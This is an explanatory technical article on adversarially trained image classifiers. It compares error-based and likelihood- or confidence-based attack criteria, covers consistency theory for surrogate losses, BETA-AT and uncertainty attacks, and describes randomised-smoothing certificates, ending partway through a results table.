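# Adversarially trained networks under attacks on likelihood and confidence

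## What counts as a successful attack

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". A slight change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make the classifier return the wrong label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an early demonstration by Christian Szegedy's group, in which a neural network labelled a slightly altered picture of a vehicle an ostrich. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an adversarial attack. One of the main defences is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples with their true labels.

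Most evaluations of adversarial training count the wrong labels a network predicts under attack. But a classifier also assigns a probability to each label, and people and other programs often act on those probabilities. An attack can cut the probability of the true label from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the predicted label. Whether that attack succeeded depends on how the evaluator defines success, and a network that does well under one definition may do badly under another.

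### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier with K classes computes a raw score for each class, its logit. If z(k) is the logit of class k, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(k) = exp z(k) / (exp z(1) + exp z(2) + … + exp z(K))

The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability.

The correct-class likelihood is the probability the model gives to the true label. Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, so a likelihood of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a likelihood of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Confidence is the probability of whichever label the model predicts, so it equals the correct-class likelihood when the prediction is right but differs when the prediction is wrong. For example, a network that gives 0.9 to "cat" for a picture of a dog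 has a confidence of 0.9 and a correct-class likelihood of at most 0.1. Computing the correct-class likelihood requires the true label, so a system in daily use can usually compute only its confidence.

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, so it is the closest of these quantities to a simple error count. The input likelihood is different from all of them. It is the probability that the model, interpreted as a generative model, assigns to the image itself.

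### Attacks within a budget, and training against them

An attacker who could change an image without limit could simply replace it, so researchers restrict how much it may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the usual limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is the perturbation budget. For images, the common choice of D is the ℓ∞ norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. They call such limits "highly limited" as a model of real threats and defend them mainly because they are well defined. A malware author, for instance, can change much of a file as long as the program still works as malware.

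Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search inside the budget. The attack starts from a random point near the original picture and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the direction in which each pixel would have to move to raise the loss. It moves every pixel a fixed step α in that direction, pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats:

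x ← Π( x + α · sign ∇L(θ, x, y) )

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the true label, L for the loss and Π for the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built adversarial training around this search. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

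The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, in which the developer adjusts θ to lower the loss on the inputs the attack has just found. With cross-entropy loss, this means raising the likelihood of the correct class at the worst point the attack can reach.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, using seven PGD steps and a budget of ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Longer searches find more errors, so accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. This bound can be far too high if a defence distorts the gradients so that the search misses adversarial inputs, a problem Carlini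 and colleagues warn of and call gradient masking.

### The criterion and the objective

The PGD search in that experiment raised cross-entropy, while the reported accuracies counted wrong labels. The quantity that a search raises or lowers is called the attack objective. It is chosen separately from the attack criterion, which is the rule for whether an altered input counts as a success.

In *Foolbox*, a Python package that runs attacks to test robustness, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) separate the success criterion from the model, the distance measure and the attack algorithm. They supplied five criteria, and the manual lists a sixth, confident misclassification. In the table, "original class" means the label of the unaltered picture.

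| Criterion | The attack succeeds when | Does success guarantee a wrong label? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | the predicted class differs from the original class | Yes |
| Top-k misclassification | the original class is not among the k most probable | Yes |
| Original-class probability | the original class's probability falls below a threshold | Only with a threshold of 1/K or less |
| Target class | the model predicts a wrong class that the attacker chose | Yes |
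| Target-class probability | that chosen class's probability rises above a threshold | Only with a threshold of 1/2 or more |
| Confident misclassification | any class but the original rises above a threshold | Only with a threshold of 1/2 or more |

Foolbox's default criterion for a successful attack is misclassification. Rauber and colleagues ask users to state the criterion whenever they publish a result. The criterion matters because Foolbox measures robustness as the smallest change that meets it, and an easier criterion can reduce that change but never increase it. For example, every misclassified picture satisfies the rule "original-class probability below 0.9", and so do many pictures that the model still labels correctly. The smallest successful change under this rule is therefore never larger than the smallest change that flips the label.

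Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of robustness, and only the first needs a criterion for a successful attack. The first is the average distance to the nearest adversarial input, so the tester must define "adversarial". The second is the average worst-case loss within the budget, which involves no pass or fail. It measures likelihood if the loss is cross-entropy, and error if the loss is one for a wrong label and zero for a right one.

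An attacker may search with one quantity and score success with another, mostly because a count of errors provides no useful gradient. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the label unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and attackers substitute a smooth loss, often cross-entropy. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which doesn't need this substitution. It starts from an input that already meets the criterion for success and moves it towards the original picture, checking at each step that it still qualifies. The method needs only a yes or no, so it accepts nearly any criterion, including a threshold on a confidence score.

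The idea of attacking a model's probabilities dates from early in this literature. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues listed "confidence reduction" first among four attacker goals, ahead of misclassification and two kinds of targeted misclassification. Three years later, the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that the literature had not yet explored it. When Carlini and colleagues discussed adversaries' goals in 2019, every case they listed was a kind of misclassification. Success still usually means causing an error. For example, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) counts an attack as successful once some wrong class's logit matches or exceeds the true class's, which is the margin test with ties counted as successes.

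### How much likelihood reveals about error

Because the class probabilities sum to one, the likelihood of the correct class can determine whether the predicted label is right. If that likelihood is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the other K − 1 classes share more than (K − 1)/K, so at least one of them has more than 1/K and the label is wrong. If it is above 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2, so none of them can exceed it and the label is right. Foolbox's manual gives the 1/K bound as a warning to users, and *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) uses the 1/2 bound in a proof about adversarially trained models.

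Between 1/K and 1/2 the likelihood settles nothing. What matters there is whether the remaining probability sits on a single rival or spreads over many. The margin m makes this exact. Dividing the softmax formula through by the correct class's term leaves a sum over the K − 1 rivals in which the largest term is exp(−m), so the correct-class likelihood p(y) must satisfy

1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−m)) ≤ p(y) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

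At a tie, where m = 0, p(y) lies between 1/K and 1/2. It equals 1/K when all the rival classes are equally probable, and approaches 1/2 when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability.

With two classes, the likelihood of the correct class determines whether the network makes an error, except in an exact tie. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, a likelihood between 0.1 and 0.5 (a cross-entropy between 2.30 and 0.69) can occur with or without an error. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, that range is 0.001 to 0.5, and an attack could in principle raise the cross-entropy to 6.9 without causing an error.

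A case with three classes shows what can go wrong inside that range. The first class is the correct one, and the attacker can reach either of two outputs within the budget. (Softmax never gives exactly zero, so read 0.00 as a rounded figure.)

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | (0.45, 0.55, 0.00) |
| Label | right | wrong |
| Correct-class likelihood | 0.40 | 0.45 |
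| Cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Margin | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Confidence | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Output A is worse for the defender than output B when judged by likelihood, although A's label is right and B's is wrong. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy and finds both will keep A. If the tester then scores by misclassification, the attack counts as a failure and the network looks robust on this image, even though the attacker also found B. Conversely, an attacker who minimizes the margin will keep B and so understate how far the likelihood can fall.

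### Calibration and temperature

Probabilities are useful to the people who act on them only if they match how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. Out of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. To measure the departure from this, a tester sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the bins' sizes. The result is the expected calibration error:

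ECE = Σ (size of bin / n) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Unlike every criterion in Foolbox's list, calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single attacked picture cannot be well or badly calibrated.

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.5%, which they reduced to 1.3% by dividing all the logits by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, which all approach 1/K as T grows, while a temperature below 1 shifts them towards a single class. Raising the temperature therefore raises the entropy, −Σ p(k) log p(k), which ranges from zero when one class has all the probability to log K when all classes are equally likely. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted label stays the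 same.

Temperature can change how outputs rank by correct-class likelihood. Setting T = 0.5 in the three-class example squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Output A becomes (0.46, 0.36, 0.18) and output B becomes (0.40, 0.60, 0.00). B now has the lower correct-class likelihood, which reverses the ranking, though neither label has changed. Temperature cannot change whether an input is misclassified, because dividing the logits by a positive number does not alter the margin's sign. It can change whether the likelihood falls below a threshold, so a developer could make a network look better or worse under that criterion without changing any decision. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats temperature as a confounder when comparing calibration between models, and the same caution seems right when comparing likelihood under attack.

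Even without an attacker, the likelihood a network assigns to the correct labels can also get worse while its error improves. Late in training on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues saw one network's test error fall from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the same test images got worse.

### Rejection, and who needs which criterion

Many systems use confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form, in which the model returns its label if the largest probability is at least a threshold t and otherwise rejects the input. Raising the threshold should reduce errors among the accepted answers but increase rejections. The best possible rule, known as Chow's rule, has the same form but uses the true class probabilities, which a network can only estimate.

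When a system can reject answers, an attacker can do harm in two ways. The attacker can get a wrong label accepted, which requires a confidence above t, or get a right label rejected, which requires no misclassification. With t = 0.5, the system in the three-class example rejects output A, whose label is right, and accepts output B, whose label is wrong.

The sensible criterion therefore depends on how the output is used. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malware filter's owner may care about only one kind of error, a malicious program classified as harmless. Correct-class likelihood matters more when another program combines the classifier's probabilities with other evidence. For example, when a speech recogniser's scores are combined with a language model's, the word the recogniser ranks first can be correct and still lose if its probability is too low. Confidence matters most for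 a self-driving car that falls back on other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure, as Guo and colleagues suggest it should.

An attacker may even want to leave accuracy unchanged. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) built an attack that makes a network more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so anyone who rejects low-confidence predictions discards correct answers first. The attacker may also be an insider. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) considers deliberate manipulation that raises a model's uncertainty for chosen groups of users, covertly denying them service while overall performance stays strong.

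Medicine already uses a system that sorts cases by confidence. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at twelve German screening sites. The software marked examinations as normal or highly suspicious only when it was confident, and left the uncertain ones unmarked for radiologists to judge. It marked 56.7% as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those and 30 seconds on the unmarked ones.

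Nobody attacked the system in that study. An attack that lowered the software's confidence on healthy women's images would produce no false diagnosis, but it would lengthen the queue of cases that need a careful look. An attack that raised its confidence in "normal" on a doubtful image would draw attention away from a woman who may need it. In the group read with the software's help, radiologists still read the examinations tagged normal and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled an arrangement in which no radiologist reads those examinations, so nobody could have caught a false "normal".

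## Theory: what training on the worst-case likelihood loss achieves

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, lowers the worst cross-entropy an attack can cause within the perturbation budget. Most people who use it want fewer wrong labels under attack, and some also want a confidence score that an attacker cannot easily change. A low worst-case cross-entropy does not guarantee either result, and theorists have tried to work out when it leads to each.

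### From low loss to few errors

If a network gives the correct class a likelihood above 1/2, it classifies the input correctly, so every error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case cross-entropy averages L over the inputs, an attacker can cause errors on at most a share L/0.69 of them. For example, if L is 0.07, that share is about 10%. This bound holds for any number of classes, but it gives no information once L reaches 0.69. It also gives a minimum loss for a known error rate. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 54% of test pictures under a twenty-step attack, so its average worst-case cross-entropy on those pictures was at least about 0.38.

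Theorists usually ask for a stronger property, called consistency. A surrogate loss, which is a loss that stands in for the error count, is consistent if driving its average towards the lowest possible value also drives the error rate towards its lowest possible value. Without an attacker, cross-entropy is consistent. So is every convex loss (one whose graph never curves downwards) that slopes downwards where the margin is zero, provided the developer may choose any classifier.

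Most work on attacks deals with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier outputs a score s and predicts its sign. For true label y, the margin is y·s and the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−y·s)). The papers often study a version of consistency that looks at one input at a time. They call it "calibration", but it is unrelated to whether a model's stated probabilities match its accuracy, so "pointwise consistency" is a safer name.

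Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, attribute the problem to inputs that are equally likely to have the label +1 or −1. Suppose a classifier gives the score +1/n at one point within the attacker's budget around such an input, −1/n at another, and scores between these two everywhere else. The attacker moves the input to the point whose score has the opposite sign to the true label. The worst-case cross-entropy is then log(1 + exp(1/n)) for either label, and the attacker always causes an error.

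| Scores within the budget | Average worst-case cross-entropy | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Between −0.1 and +0.1 | 0.744 | 100% |
| Between −0.01 and +0.01 | 0.698 | 100% |
| Between −0.001 and +0.001 | 0.694 | 100% |
| +0.001 everywhere | 0.693 | 50% |

No classifier can get an expected loss below log 2 = 0.693 on this input, because its label is unpredictable. As n grows, the first kind of classifier gets arbitrarily close to that minimum, yet the attacker can make it misclassify every time. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong only half the time. With scores of ±0.01, the probability of the label +1 varies between 0.4975 and 0.5025, which is enough to change the predicted label but hardly changes the likelihood.

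The same thing happens with any convex loss φ. At equal odds the average loss is ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s), which is convex and symmetric, so it is lowest at s = 0, on the decision boundary. Meunier and colleagues prove that a continuous loss can be pointwise consistent under attack only if s = 0 does not minimise this average. No convex loss, including cross-entropy, meets this condition.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, had already proved a version of this for linear classifiers. They proposed non-convex losses, such as a shifted ramp, which is flat, then slopes down, then is flat again. In one simulation, the best linear classifier under the ramp loss left 1.2% of inputs close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across, compared with 10.4% under a convex hinge loss, although the hinge classifier made fewer errors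 without an attack. A practical drawback of these non-convex losses is that a badly misclassified input falls on the flat part, where there is no gradient to learn from.

The 2020 version of that paper also claimed that pointwise consistency was enough for full consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, refuted the claim with a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew it in a corrigendum. Awasthi and colleagues proved that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers on every data distribution. They also showed that convex losses taken at the worst point in the budget, the kind that adversarial training uses, are not pointwise consistent for networks with one hidden layer.

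The earlier papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues consider this convention unsuitable for studying consistency. Their own negative result for convex losses does not depend on it, and neither does the coin-flip example above.

In two simulations with linear classifiers in the plane, Awasthi and colleagues measured how much the failure raises the error rate under attack. In the first, they placed inputs evenly around a circle and made the labels in one quarter of it noisy. The best classifier had an error rate of 50.0% under attack. Classifiers fitted with hinge, ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses pointed about 37 degrees away from the best one, but their error rates were only about 52.6%. The second simulation had no label noise, and one classifier could withstand every attack within the budget. Classifiers fitted with the same four kinds of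 loss had error rates between 7.0% and 7.8%.

The second result is potentially more worrying because it does not require coin-flip labels, which most photographs lack, but it assumes a weight vector of fixed length. Awasthi and colleagues fixed the length so that the classifier could not lower its loss by scaling up its scores, as a neural network usually can. If some network withstands every attack with a positive margin, multiplying its logits by a large number brings the worst-case cross-entropy close to zero, and by the L/0.69 bound the error rate must then be close to zero too. Bao and colleagues show that convex losses can also pass the pointwise test for linear classifiers if no input has nearly equal odds for the two labels.

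Worst-case cross-entropy is a good substitute for worst-case error when a network can achieve a small loss on nearly all inputs. It is least reliable when many inputs stay near the network's decision boundary however it is trained. CIFAR-10 networks such as Mądry's misclassify about half the test images under attack, so they are far from achieving a small loss on nearly all inputs.

### Giving the attacker a different objective

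The coin-flip problem comes from the defender's loss. The attacker has a separate problem, because the input with the highest cross-entropy may be one that the network still labels correctly, as with outputs A and B earlier. This can happen only with three or more classes, because with two classes the cross-entropy always rises as the margin falls.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the min-max formulation has a basic flaw because the attacker maximises cross-entropy. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error count, so the defender can limit errors by minimising it. But maximising it doesn't guarantee that the attacker will cause any errors, because the bound can rise while the error count stays at zero.

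They construct a linear classifier for which even a perfect search fails. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in the plane, and the three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and has logits (1, 0, 0). The attacker may move it by up to 0.8 in any direction.

| | Maximising cross-entropy | Minimising the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | (0, −0.20) | (0.57, −0.43) |
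| Logits | (0.20, 0, 0) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) |
| Cross-entropy | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Label | right | wrong |

The attacker maximises cross-entropy by using the whole budget to lower the correct class's logit, but that logit remains the largest. An attacker minimising the margin moves diagonally instead, which lowers the correct class's logit less but raises one rival's logit above it.

Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker work on the margin directly. For each wrong class j, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the logit of j minus the logit of the correct class, and then keeps the best result over all j. If the highest value is positive, the altered input is misclassified. If it is negative, no input within the budget is misclassified. This restates the attacker's problem exactly, with a quantity that has a useful gradient. The defender still minimises cross-entropy,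 but on the inputs this attacker finds:

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* maximises, over allowed δ and wrong classes j, z(j) − z(y) at x + δ

The two players now optimise different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The exactness applies only to the true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network may not reach.

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for Best Targeted Attack, and the matching training method BETA-AT. BETA runs one search per wrong class, so nine on CIFAR-10, and training with it takes considerably longer than ordinary adversarial training. They compared BETA-AT on CIFAR-10 with PGD training and two established variants, TRADES and MART. Every method trained a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks they ran. "Best" is the version that did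 best on held-out data during training, and "last" is the version at the end.

| Training method (attack steps) | Accuracy without attack, best | Lowest accuracy under attack, best | Lowest accuracy under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (10) | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES (10) | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART (10) | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA-AT (10) | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-AT (20) | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

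The last column shows the larger difference. In ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under attack peaks soon after the developer first reduces the learning rate and then declines, which is called robust overfitting. BETA-AT's accuracy barely declined. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. BETA-AT changes the attacker's objective, but it also replaces one search per picture with nine, so the training pictures are altered in more varied ways. Running nine targeted searches with cross-entropy could separate the two effects. The evidence also comes from only one kind of network on one dataset. If a developer keeps the best version of the network instead of the last, switching from ten-step PGD to ten-step BETA-AT gains only 0.7 points and takes much more computation.

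BETA does better at testing networks. On nine of the strongest published CIFAR-10 models, thirty steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time on average. But with the same number of steps, a targeted attack already in AutoAttack did slightly better than BETA on eight of the models and tied on the other. Aiming at each wrong class in turn seems to matter more than the details of BETA.

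The new formulation also does not solve the coin-flip problem. With two classes, BETA-AT has the same ideal solution as ordinary adversarial training, because the attacker who minimises the margin also maximises cross-entropy. The defender still minimises a convex loss and can come arbitrarily close to its minimum even when every attack succeeds. Robey and colleagues suggest that future work could analyse BETA using Frank and Niles-Weed's 2023 consistency results for margin losses.

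### What happens to confidence

Attacks that target the error count give the defender little information about confidence. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025) ask whether adversarial training also protects confidence, without a defence designed for that purpose. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the output. Their overconfidence attack searches within the budget for the lowest entropy, and their underconfidence attack searches for the highest. (The 2024 preprint swaps the maximum and minimum in these definitions, and the published version corrects them.) Neither definition requires the predicted label to stay the same.

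Their theory covers two classes, A and B. For a given input, let z be the true probability of A, and let α be the probability the network gives to A. With ordinary training the average cross-entropy is

−z·log α − (1 − z)·log(1 − α)

which is lowest at α = z. An ideally trained network therefore reports the true probability.

Now add an attacker who can lower the probability of the correct class by an amount β, the attack strength. If the true label is A, the attacker reduces its probability from α to α − β. If the true label is B, the attacker reduces its probability from 1 − α to 1 − α − β. The average loss becomes

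−z·log(α − β) − (1 − z)·log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives z/(α − β) = (1 − z)/(1 − α − β), and solving for α gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

This is the same as α − ½ = (1 − 2β)(z − ½), so the attacker's presence shrinks the distance from an even split by a factor of 1 − 2β. If the true label is A, the probability of A under attack is z(1 − 2β). The numbers for an input with z = 0.9 are as follows.

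| Attack strength β | Output without attack, α | Entropy of that output | Probability of A under attack, if A is the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The attack flips the predicted label once β exceeds about 0.22, so the label changes at β = 0.3 but not at β = 0.2. In both cases the network is underconfident on the unaltered input, with a confidence of 0.74 or 0.66 when the true probability is 0.9. Ledda and colleagues state a general theorem that an adversarially trained network's output on an unaltered input has at least as much entropy as a normally trained network's.

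The derivation's weakest premise is that β stays fixed as α varies. The attack strength β measures how far the network's own output moves within the budget, so training can change it. For a single input considered alone, the network could give the same output everywhere within the budget. Then β is zero, the best output is again α = z, and the underconfidence disappears. Meunier and colleagues prove more generally that, for continuous losses of the margin, the lowest achievable loss at a single input is the same with an attacker as without one.

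A network cannot always be constant around every input. Suppose a picture of class A and a picture of class B are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same third picture. If the network gives A probability p on that third picture, the worst-case losses for the two originals are at least −log p and −log(1 − p), and the sum of these bounds is lowest at p = ½. This conflict is a reason for cautious outputs, but it fixes the output only on the shared picture. On the original A picture, the network could give A a probability of 0.6 or 0.99 without changing the worst-case loss, as long as A's probability stays at ½ or more throughout that picture's attack budget. The same holds for B.

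The theorem also depends on the attacker being equally strong in both directions. Ledda and colleagues begin with separate strengths, β_A for lowering the probability of A and β_B for lowering the probability of B, and then replace both with the larger one for simplicity. If they are kept separate, the best output is

α = z + (1 − z)·β_A − z·β_B

With z = 0.9, β_A = 0.3 and β_B = 0.02, this gives α = 0.912. The network is now slightly overconfident, which contradicts the theorem's conclusion. Such an imbalance between β_A and β_B is plausible when a network is already confident in A, since B's probability has little room to fall.

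The formula also fails when the label is certain. If z = 1, the term for class B drops out of the loss, and the remaining term, −log(α − β), keeps falling as α rises to 1. With β still fixed, the best output is then full confidence, while the formula gives 1 − β. This matters because a typical training set contains each picture once, with one label. The derivation avoids the problem by assuming unlimited data with ambiguous inputs.

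In practice, most of the 23 published robust models that Ledda and colleagues measured were underconfident on unaltered pictures. Their formula could explain this, and so could conflicts between neighbouring inputs.

### From cautious outputs to resistance against attack

Ledda and colleagues then argue that adversarial training protects against both kinds of confidence attack. For underconfidence attacks, they note that with two classes, entropy reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.693) at the decision boundary, where the label flips. A network that prevents the flip therefore keeps the entropy below that maximum.

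The protection may be very small, however. In the example with β = 0.2, the attacker lowers the probability of A to 0.54, but the label doesn't change. The entropy there is 0.690, which is almost the maximum. Someone who sends uncertain cases to a human would have to send this one, even though the attack failed by the usual criterion.

For overconfidence attacks the argument is informal. An adversarially trained network starts with higher entropy, so an attacker must lower it further to reach a given value. But the theorem does not limit how far the attacker can move the output, and a higher starting point leaves more entropy to remove. For example, raising the logit of A by 1 relative to B lowers the entropy by about 0.22 if the network initially gives A a probability of 0.74, but only by about 0.16 if that probability is 0.90. Adversarial training may well make the logits harder to move,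 which would outweigh this effect, but the theorem does not show this.

The argument about the boundary fails altogether with many classes. Suppose a ten-class network under attack gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and each of the other nine about 0.067. The correct class is still six times as probable as any other, yet the entropy is 1.99, out of a possible 2.30. If two classes instead share nearly all the probability equally, the label is about to flip, but the entropy is only about 0.69. An attacker who wants high entropy would therefore look for different inputs from one who wants a wrong label, and preventing wrong labels does not usefully limit the entropy an attacker can reach.

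Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. They describe such theory as a guide for research, not a final account.

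## Certificates: guaranteed bounds on confidence

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change smaller than a stated size can push the network's output past a stated limit, so it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Ledda and colleagues' theory gives no such limit on how far an attacker can move a network's probabilities. The main way to certify large networks is randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019.

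### How smoothing limits an attacker

Smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier. The tester makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the copies through the network and averages the outputs. This average is the output of a new model, the smoothed classifier. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the original one, so the average cannot change much.

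The certificate measures the size R of a change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose a class has an average score of p. In the worst case, the base classifier gives that class a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the attacker moves the picture straight towards the 0 side. A move of length R shifts the cloud by R/σ standard deviations, which gives

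smoothed score after the attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, prove this bound and a matching upper bound with a plus sign. The score therefore stays above a threshold c within the radius

R = σ · [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(c) ]

The table below lists the guaranteed radius under each criterion for σ = 0.5 and a smoothed score of 0.9. The last column converts each radius into an equal change to all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

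| What the smoothed score must do | Certified radius | Equal change per pixel value (scale 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above 0.1 | 1.28 | 5.9 |
| Stay above 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| Stay above 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Stay below 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.8 |

A score above 0.5 guarantees the label, so the certified radius for the label is almost three times the radius within which the score is guaranteed to stay above 0.8. The label's radius may be even larger if the remaining probability is spread over many classes. For example, if the class with the second-highest score has a smoothed score of 0.02, combining the lower bound for the predicted class with the upper bound for this second class extends the radius to 0.83.

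These radii are small compared with the usual attack budget. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 out of 255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, which is larger than every radius in the table.

### Votes are not confidence

The standard procedure certifies only the label. As *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes it, the procedure selects the label that the base classifier predicts most often on a small batch of noisy copies, then uses a larger batch to compute a lower confidence bound on how often the classifier predicts that label. If the bound is 0.5 or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it puts the bound into the formula above with c = 0.5. Researchers typically use 100,000 copies and accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

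Each copy counts as one vote, however unsure the network is. Kumar and colleagues describe a two-class network that picks the same class on 95% of the copies, each time with very low confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius for the label is 0.82, even if the network's confidence is only 0.51 on every copy. Kumar and colleagues also compared certified radii with the networks' scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet pictures had a large radius and a low score.

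Kumar and colleagues therefore average the scores instead of the votes, and also use their distribution. If every noisy copy scores 0.55 and σ = 0.5, the formula above guarantees a score above 0.5 only within a radius of about 0.06. The formula uses only the average, so it has to allow for a base classifier whose score jumps between 0 and 1, even though the scores in this example don't jump. Their method bounds the share of copies that score above each of many levels and adds up the worst cases. With 100,000 copies, it would give a radius of about 0.58 in this example. On real pictures with σ = 0.25, it certified noticeably more test images than the simple bound, for instance at a radius of 0.25.

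The method limits how far the smoothed confidence can fall, but Kumar and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee the confidence was accurate to begin with.

### Training for larger radii, and what it costs

The base classifier must predict well on noisy pictures, so developers train it on them. SmoothAdv, introduced by Salman and colleagues in 2019, also applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Two later methods use confidence to decide what to train on. Here "confidence" means the share of noisy copies that vote for a label. This share determines the certified radius.

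Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) noticed in *SmoothMix* that smoothed classifiers become very confident in wrong answers under attack. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the correct class's average share of the votes fell from 66% without an attack to 24% at a radius of 2 and 11% at a radius of 5. The strongest wrong class's share rose from 24% to 60% and then 82%. When a classifier is confidently wrong near a picture, the radius that a tester can certify for that picture is smaller. SmoothMix therefore searches for an adversarial picture without a strict budget, blends it with the original, and trains the network to be less certain as the blend moves away from the original. The blend is never more than half adversarial, because the adversarial picture may really look like another class.

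Its successor, CAT-RS (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022, *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*), adjusts the training to how hard each picture is. It makes four noisy copies of each picture and estimates how often the network labels them correctly. For a hard picture, it trains only on the easiest copies. It adds a worst-case loss, found by an adversarial search over the noise, only for pictures the network already handles well.

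The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Each figure is the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius above the one shown.

| Training method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
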